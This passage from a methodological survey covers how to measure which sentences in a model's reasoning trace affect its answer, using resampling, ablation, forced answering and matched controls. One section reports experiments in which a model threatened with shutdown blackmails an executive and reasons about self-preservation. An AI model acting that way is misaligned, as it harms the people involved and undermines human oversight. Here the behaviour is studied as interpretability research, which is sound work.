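Resampling has to use the question the model had when it wrote the trace, which here is the version with 4 boxes. The answer also has to vary, because resampling will show no effect if every new continuation reaches 42, with or without S4.

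### A formula for counterfactual importance

For each sentence Sᵢ, Bogdan and colleagues compare two sets of 100 continuations. One set starts after Sᵢ, so the sentence stays in place. The other starts before it, so the model writes a replacement Tᵢ and continues from there. Each set gives a distribution of final answers, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ:

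D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × log[P(a) / Q(a)]

It is 0 if the distributions are identical. The replacement is often just a rewording of the original sentence, and such continuations reveal little about what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore leave them out:

counterfactual importance of Sᵢ = D[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

A is the answer when Sᵢ stays, A′ is the answer when the model replaces Sᵢ with Tᵢ, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The method turns both sentences into vectors and counts them as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity in the paper's data, so about half of all replacements count as different, whatever they mean.

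Suppose resampling S4 gives these invented results:

| Continuations | Number | Reached 42 |
|---|---|---|
| After S4 | 100 | 90 |
| From before S4, replacement means the same | 70 | 63 |
| From before S4, replacement differs | 30 | 18 |

If we treat all the wrong answers as one answer, the divergence is 0.04 without the filter (81% against 90%) and 0.31 with it (60% against 90%). The unfiltered measure underestimates the sentence's importance here because the 70 rewordings bring the two distributions closer together. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may instead overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat.

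The filter makes the estimate noisier. With 30 different replacements, the 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points; with only five, it would be about 22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure is unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original.

### Stopping the model or letting it continue

The main experiments used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of these problems, 20 in total.

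One study compared resampling with forced answering, which stops the model after a sentence and adds a phrase that makes it state its final answer at once. The study did this 100 times per sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers forced just before and just after it.

Calculations ranked above plans and expressions of doubt only under forced answering. Removing a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately. But if the model can continue reasoning, it often redoes the calculation, because the earlier sentences already lead to it. Consistent with this, regenerated sentences differed in meaning from the originals less often for calculations than for plans and expressions of doubt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

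One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits (110). Under resampling, the chance of a correct answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Forced answering did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, presumably because the model had not yet done the conversion.

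Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the correct answer. One of those two, like sentence 13, proposed converting to decimal, so the filter should remove it. Deleting sentence 13 from the finished trace would probably change little, because later sentences carry out the conversion anyway.

### Suppressing attention to one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues suppressed attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence by averaging the changes in the model's predictions for that later sentence's tokens.

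Resampling gives a comparable figure for a sentence Sᵢ and a later sentence F:

effect of Sᵢ on F = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

F counts as appearing if the continuation contains a sentence similar enough to it. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

The two methods agreed only modestly on which pairs had the strongest links. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, but averaged 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, it averaged 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but the correlations are too low for one method to replace the other.

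The two methods agree better at short distances, probably because a sentence often influences a distant one through the sentences in between, and attention suppression keeps the wording of those sentences fixed.

### A replication on legal cases

In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied these methods to legal reasoning in a five-day course project described on the forum LessWrong. They had models reason about 92 invented criminal cases and give a verdict of guilty or innocent. For the main resampling test, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 18 cases where each verdict came up at least three times in ten attempts.

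The most important sentences mostly recalled facts, rather than stating plans or expressing doubt. The project's explanation is that the task requires combining many facts to reach a verdict. It is therefore risky to assume that plans matter most outside mathematics.

JeaniceK and colleagues also found very little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on different measures, and they contrast this with the "high" correlations in the original study. But those correlations were only 0.20 and 0.34, so the results conflict less than the contrast suggests. The evidence for little overlap is also weak, because they judged it from selected examples and used an 8-billion-parameter model for the links between sentences but the 70-billion-parameter model for resampling.

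Their test of those links also differed from the original because they deleted sentences instead of masking attention to them. Some of the long-range links they found connected sentences that shared phrases such as "The prosecution says". The model may have been repeating the earlier sentence's wording without using its content.

### Sentences the model could have written itself

When a researcher inserts a sentence and lets the model continue, the effect can depend on where the sentence came from. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using fictional office scenarios. In one, the model reads emails saying that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that day, and it sometimes responds with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter it, such as doubts or ethical concerns, and measured the change in the blackmail rate.

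The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or from one of the same model's other traces. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at that point and chose those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had effects close to zero, while the on-policy sentences had larger effects, and some kinds reduced the blackmail rate by up to 100%. The pattern was similar when they inserted sentences at random positions.

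They also classified what the model wrote just after each insertion, both in the blackmail scenario and on mathematics problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
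| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. In the blackmail scenario, the on-policy sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than the off-policy sentences did, but they had a much larger effect on the outcome. The model may have later dropped the plans that the off-policy sentences prompted, or those plans may have been other ways of threatening the executive.

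In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often and on-policy sentences had no effect most often, so off-policy sentences are not always weaker. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

The inserted sentences also differed in content. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, while one of the on-policy sentences, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the idea before it. Part of the on-policy sentences' advantage may come from how specific they are.

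These results mean that when a handwritten replacement has no effect, this is weak evidence that the original sentence was unimportant. The model may have ignored the replacement because it did not fit. Choosing a replacement from sentences the model generates at that point is safer.

But such a sentence only has to fit the text before it, so it may not fit the text after it. Suppose the replacement for S5 is "First, take away the 6 broken pens." S7 then subtracts the same 6 pens again, from a 48 that no longer has a source in the trace. The researcher can choose a replacement that also fits the later sentences, or let the model rewrite those sentences, in which case the substitution becomes resampling.

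### Removed content often returns

After a researcher removes a sentence, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience, in four steps:

1. Resample the trace from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, cut the trace there and resample again.
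4. Stop when the content no longer returns, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

The resilience score is the number of rounds that the content survives. They then calculate importance using only continuations where the content never returns:

importance with the content absent = D[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

In blackmail traces from four models, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of regeneration. Their importance was close to zero, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans scored higher, although all types of sentence had looked similarly important under the original measure.

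Under the stricter condition, the high score for plans may partly reflect which continuations the researchers kept. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone will probably not end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to leave the plan out. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because this kind of selection would be more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide one.

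A deletion can also look harmless because the model writes the deleted content again, as in the mathematics experiments of Chen and colleagues. A researcher can avoid this by scoring fixed answers immediately after the edited trace. If the model has to write freely, the researcher can search the new text for the deleted content and report how often it returned. Neither step solves the problem of redundancy within the fixed trace.

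### When the answer settles

Forced answering can also show when further reasoning stops changing the answer. Scalena and colleagues used it to find the sentence that raises confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. This boundary usually came well before the reasoning ended. For Gemma-4-26B, it often came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and for gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43 to 68%.

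They then tested the text on each side of the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 and then forced the model to answer. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
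| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early numbers clearly matter more in this test, but the two edits differ in more than which numbers changed. The researchers also removed everything after the boundary when they changed numbers before it, whereas they left the early reasoning intact when they changed later numbers. A useful further test would change the early numbers and keep the later text, because the later text might be enough to support the answer by itself.

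Scalena and colleagues conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little to no effect on the answer. Their truncation test shows that the model usually doesn't need that reasoning to answer. But changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model uses that text to some extent when it is there.

The boundary also marks the point at which the model would give its final answer if its reasoning were cut off. Scalena and colleagues note that the phrase that forces an answer may make the model give one it would otherwise have kept reconsidering. In the base-16 example, the model first stated the correct answer in sentence 41, but resampling placed the turning point at sentence 13. A model can therefore become likely to reach an answer long before it can state it.

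Models do not always settle on an answer early. JeaniceK and colleagues forced a verdict after each sentence and found that the model's preference could still shift in the last few sentences. Late shifts may be more likely in legal cases with evidence on both sides than in mathematics problems.

### Can importance be read from the text?

Resampling every sentence of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' data would take about 14,400 continuations, so it would save a lot of computation if the text itself revealed which steps matter. Du and colleagues tested this with traces from Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They sampled 50 continuations at each step and calculated the step's advantage:

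advantage = P(original answer | after the step) − P(original answer | before the step)

In the S4 example, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. Unlike the KL divergence, it shows whether a step makes the original answer more or less likely, and it ignores shifts among other answers. But it doesn't filter out rewordings, so a step the model nearly always writes has an advantage close to 0.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in one set of test traces from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

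Two steps from one geometry solution show why the steps that affect an answer are hard to recognise. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made "an error in the problem setup", and the probability of its final answer did not change. In the second, it wrote that there might be an error "in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked language models to rate each step's importance and also trained models to predict it. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every consequential step ranks above all the others and about 0.02 if these steps are ranked randomly. They estimated that even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.5 to 0.6, because the measured importance is noisy.

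The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of this ceiling on problems from the benchmarks used for training. The trained models reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, but 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct ones. This gap may be partly because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. For correct responses, the wording of a step is evidently a poor guide to how much it contributed.

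### Choosing between the two

A step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning. Each intermediate result is necessary, but none makes the correct answer more likely, because the model would have worked it out anyway. They argue that this is not a flaw, since the step doesn't improve one's prediction of the answer.

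The same is true of S5 if the model always goes on to calculate 4 × 12 = 48. Resampling would then give S5 an advantage of zero, yet deleting it from the finished trace could still change the answer. Using both methods on one sentence can therefore be informative:

| Effect of ablation | Effect of resampling | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The model uses the sentence when it reads the trace, but would usually have written something equivalent |
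| Small | Large | The sentence guided the reasoning, and later sentences now hold the result |
| Large | Large | The sentence guided the reasoning and still supports the answer |
| Small | Small | The sentence is unimportant, or the same support is available elsewhere |

Resampling is most useful on problems that the model solves only some of the time. In 24% of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, a correct ending was likely from the first step onward. That share rose to 61% when Du and colleagues turned on the model's thinking mode. In such responses, no single step can raise the chance of success by much. Ablation can still show which sentences the model relies on when it reads them.

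Researchers should ablate to find which sentences a model uses when it reads a fixed trace, such as reasoning carried over from an earlier turn, and resample to find how the trace led to its answer, including where it went wrong.

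## Judging what a result supports

An edit may have a large effect that its control does not, have no effect, or shift the answer margin without changing the written answer. Each result supports different claims and calls for different further tests.

### A large effect that the control does not share

Suppose that deleting the evidence from many traces like the pen trace usually changes the answer from 42 to 30, while deleting a similar amount of other text has almost no effect. The researcher can then claim that when this model reads these traces, the evidence sentences together support the original answer more than the other text does.

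That claim applies only to the sentences as a group, and only to how the model reads them. Testing the effect of S5 alone requires deleting the sentences separately, and testing how S5 affected what the model wrote next requires resampling. Neither test would show that the trace is an accurate record of how the model first reached 42.

### Is the edited text too strange?

Models rarely process reasoning with its middle missing, so the answer might change because the text is unusual rather than because evidence is gone. Researchers faced the same objection earlier when they erased pixels to find which ones mattered for an image classifier's output.

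Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered images are unlike its training data. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original classifier failed mostly because it had not been trained on images like these.

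Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important, trains a new classifier on the damaged images, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletion. Several popular explanation methods did no better than random deletion.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different classifier from the one whose behaviour needed explaining. This matters in their test on artificial data, where only four of 16 features held information about the label. The researchers deleted the other 12 first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. The original model probably did depend on those 12 features, since all 16 shared a source of noise and it could use the uninformative ones to cancel it. Hooker and colleagues, however, count the early fall in accuracy as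 misleading.

Ablating a trace is meant to measure what an existing model uses, whereas retraining measures what information remains in the data. Retraining can also introduce errors. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained classifier can learn to guess the label from the pattern of deleted pixels, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores.

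Matched controls address the objection without changing the model. If any gap in the text were enough to change the answer, the control would change it too. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the control barely changed the margin. Reversing the order of the evidence also produces strange text, but it changed the margin less than a quarter as much as deleting the evidence did.

This is a good reply, but the control may leave more natural text than deleting the evidence does. Without S1 and S4, the pen trace is still a complete solution. The gap left by deleting the evidence might instead lead the model to ignore the trace and solve the question again, which would also produce 30.

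A coherent substitution could help decide. The researcher rewrites the evidence for 5 boxes, so that S5 reads "So there are 5 × 12 = 60 pens" and S7 reads "That leaves 60 − 6", and deletes S8. The edited text is about as ordinary as the original but supports 54, a number that appears nowhere in the trace or the question. If the model answers 54, it is using what the sentences state.

### When a model cannot do without its reasoning

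For some tasks, theory predicts that removing the whole trace must lower accuracy. A model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through its layers. A longer input lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many consecutive steps it can take in that pass. Each token it writes and reads back gives it another pass, so a long trace allows many more consecutive steps.

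*Ceiling of a Task* treats a single pass as a shallow circuit, a computation whose number of consecutive steps does not grow with the input. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. The paper proves that if someone replaces the trace with text produced by a shallow computation that does not read the trace, such as filler,

accuracy after the replacement ≤ ceiling

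loss of accuracy ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

Producing the filler and then answering in one pass is itself a shallow computation, so it cannot be more accurate than the best shallow computation. If that best accuracy is 40% and a model gets 90% right with its trace, replacing the trace with filler must lower the model's accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, however it was trained.

The paper tests this on a task that amounts to tracking an object through a series of rotations. The model has to name the final orientation out of 60 possibilities, so guessing succeeds 1.67% of the time. The ceiling approaches this figure as the series gets longer, assuming that shallow circuits cannot solve the task exactly, which is unproven.

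Small transformers that learned to write down the result after every rotation solved series of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced this trace, they got between 1.48% and 1.88% right. Four Qwen3 models also received the task described in words. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of the four-rotation problems with its own trace. With filler, no model exceeded 3% at any length.

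The same models did just as badly with filler on two similar tasks whose ceiling is 100%:

| Task, four steps, Qwen3-32B | Ceiling | With its trace | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | near guessing for long series | 62% | 1% |
| First comparison task | 100% | 60% | 1% |
| Second comparison task | 100% | 65% | 3% |

The paper predicted almost no loss on the comparison tasks, but this prediction was wrong. The tasks have a shallow solution, which the models had evidently not learned. A large loss therefore shows that the tested model needed its trace, but does not show that every model would.

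The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and how long depends on the network, so it guarantees nothing about a problem as short as the pen question. An eight-layer transformer trained to answer without writing a trace still got 88.6% right on series of 64 rotations.

It also doesn't cover deleting selected sentences, because choosing them requires reading the trace, and the rest of the trace stays. The paper proves that a drop in accuracy after this kind of edit can come entirely from how the model reads. The proof uses two transformers that write identical traces and always answer correctly. When the tokens are shuffled, one still answers perfectly and the other does little better than guessing, although the answer can still be recovered from the shuffled text.

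*Ceiling of a Task* concludes that such a drop reveals nothing about the trace itself. That is right about the information the trace holds, but a researcher studying which sentences this model uses wants to find differences in how two models read the same trace.

Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered four open models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of real mathematics problems, by 52 to 60 points. The models still solved 13 to 33% of the problems when they had to answer immediately. These figures measure how much each model needed its trace under that restriction, but they do not show how much of the loss was unavoidable.

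### No effect

If deleting S5 changes nothing, the researcher can claim that the model did not need S5 while the other sentences were in place. Testing more cases makes this claim stronger. If none of 50 answers changes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of changed answers still reaches about 7%.

Several explanations are possible, and each suggests a different test:

| Possible explanation | Further test |
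|---|---|
| Other sentences offer the same support | Delete them together |
| The model copies the stated answer | Remove every mention of the answer and repeat the edit |
| The model works out the missing step again | Make it answer immediately |
| The model can answer from the question alone | Remove the whole trace |
| The model had settled on the answer before it began to reason | Look for the answer in its activations before the trace |

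*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* investigates the last explanation with five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, social behaviour, sports and logic. For each model and task, the researchers took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then scored new questions by how closely the activations at that token aligned with it.

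The table shows how well this score predicted the final answer, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The other columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots or with a misleading version. Each range covers the five models.

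| Task | AUC before reasoning | Changed with dots | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronism questions, the answer was almost fully predictable before the reasoning began, and removing the reasoning rarely changed it. Yet misleading reasoning changed most of the answers. The paper describes such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model forms them early but later text can overturn them. An answer that stays the same after reasoning is deleted is therefore not evidence enough that the model ignores its reasoning.

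The logic results show that a model able to answer without the trace has not necessarily settled the answer beforehand. For the two smallest Qwen models, the dots changed none of the 50 answers, but the activations before the reasoning predicted the answer only moderately well (0.707 and 0.690). These models may have worked out the answer after the dots, or settled it earlier in a form that this simple method could not detect.

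Predicting the answer from activations also does not prove that the model uses them. The researchers therefore tried steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote. In most combinations of model and task, this changed answers much more often than adding a random direction of the same size. But they added it at every token, including those of the final answer, so they may have influenced the answer directly, as the paper acknowledges.

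In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained to reason at length, the activations were less predictive on every task except anachronisms, and steering barely changed the answers. This may mean that reasoning models less often settle on an answer early, but one model is weak evidence.

A conflict between the trace and the question removes much of this difficulty. The question gives 3 boxes, so a model that computed its answer before writing the trace should have got 30. If it still writes 42 without S5, the rest of the trace must support 42.

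### A changed margin and an unchanged answer

Suppose the model reads the old pen trace and still answers 30. Deleting the trace raises the margin of 30 over 42 from +1.0 to +1.6 but doesn't change the answer. The researcher can claim that the trace shifted the model's preference towards 42 relative to 30, but would need another test to find out whether this weak influence has practical consequences.

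Fan and colleagues tested 2,456 cases where the model had given the current answer despite the old trace. In the pen example, the model's new reasoning would be something like "There are now 3 boxes, so there are 36 pens." The researchers deleted the evidence from this reasoning, kept the question and the current image, and let the model continue. They did the same in matched conversations that had never contained the old trace. The table shows how often the model then gave the prior answer.

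| | New reasoning intact | Evidence removed from new reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old trace in context | 9.81% | 69.01% |
| No old trace | 1.34% | 7.17% |

Removing the new evidence raised the prior-answer rate by 59.20 points with the old trace and by 5.83 points without it, so the old trace was associated with an additional effect of about 53.4 points. This additional effect was positive in all 16 models. It was 71.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 32.7 for InternVL2-8B.

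A corrected answer can therefore depend on the new reasoning staying in the context. But the test does not show that the old trace strongly influenced the answer while the new reasoning was present. Once the new evidence is gone, the old trace is the only detailed argument left, whereas the matched conversations contain no argument for the prior answer. Deleting other text of the same length from the new reasoning would show how much of the relapse comes from losing the evidence rather than from deleting text in general.

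The researchers also kept the new reasoning in place and either repeated the question or asked for a new calculation. In the pen example, doubling the answer gives 60 for a model that starts from 30 and 84 for one that starts from 42. The new calculations used 2,384 cases with suitable numerical answers. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the old trace, then with it.

| Follow-up | Earlier answer with the old trace | Matches current answer | Matches prior answer |
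|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Current | 54.80% → 52.67% | 0.57% → 1.55% |
| Same question | Prior | 56.77% → 16.89% | 0.88% → 35.93% |
| New calculation | Current | 72.94% → 53.95% | 4.64% → 4.71% |
| New calculation | Prior | 76.02% → 10.82% | 8.83% → 54.11% |

For the new calculation, "current" and "prior" mean its results when applied to those answers. The paper's main text describes the last change as a fall of 45.28 points, but its tables show a rise.

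Where the model had already corrected itself, repeating the question rarely brought back the prior answer. On the new calculation, correct results fell by 18.99 points, but results based on the prior answer hardly increased. Neutral filler lowered correct results by 5.93 points, so extra text alone does not explain the other 13 or so. The old trace seems to have disrupted the calculation without supplying the outdated number.

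When the model had kept the prior answer, the outdated number often carried over into the new calculation. But the context contained both the old trace and the model's more recent response repeating its answer, so the number could have come from either. Deleting each separately would help show which was the source.

### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Most of these experiments used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly because researchers must supply an edited trace and read the probabilities of fixed answers. All 16 models in Fan and colleagues' study have at most about 32 billion parameters. Some other studies tested commercial models, such as Wang and Wei's with GPT-4o, but evidence about the largest ones is scarce.

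Extrapolating from model size is risky. In all five model families where Fan and colleagues could compare sizes, larger models gave the current answer more often when the user asked the question again with the old trace still in place. But in four of those families, deleting the old evidence also affected the margin more in larger models. Larger models may therefore recover more often without becoming less sensitive to the old evidence. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of eligible cases.

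The exact wording of the prompt matters less, at least for the four Qwen3-VL models that Fan and colleagues checked. Across ten versions of the sentence about looking at the figure again, the standard deviations of the current-answer and prior-answer rates were at most 3.1 points. Replacing that sentence with "Let me continue the reasoning" changed the rates by at most 0.8 points.

The tasks are a greater limitation because most are short mathematics or multiple-choice questions with one easily checked answer. Results may differ for long projects with no single correct answer and for programming, where even reordering the reasoning did more damage than in mathematics.

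### What to report

1. The model and its settings, who wrote the traces, and whether the model continued from the trace or received it in a new turn.
2. The rule for choosing cases, the number excluded, and the model's accuracy without the trace.
3. The rule for marking sentences, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing any results.
4. The exact edit, with examples of the edited text.
5. The sentences, tokens and mentions of the answer that the edit and its control each removed, including any shortfall.
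6. The results with the stated answer present and with every mention of it removed.
7. The rates of current, prior, both and neither, along with the separate scores behind the answer margin.
8. The effects of the edit and the control separately, and their paired difference with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated questions.
9. How much the model could write before answering, and how often it restored the deleted content.
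10. Whether the claim concerns a group or a single sentence, and whether it concerns reading the trace or writing it.
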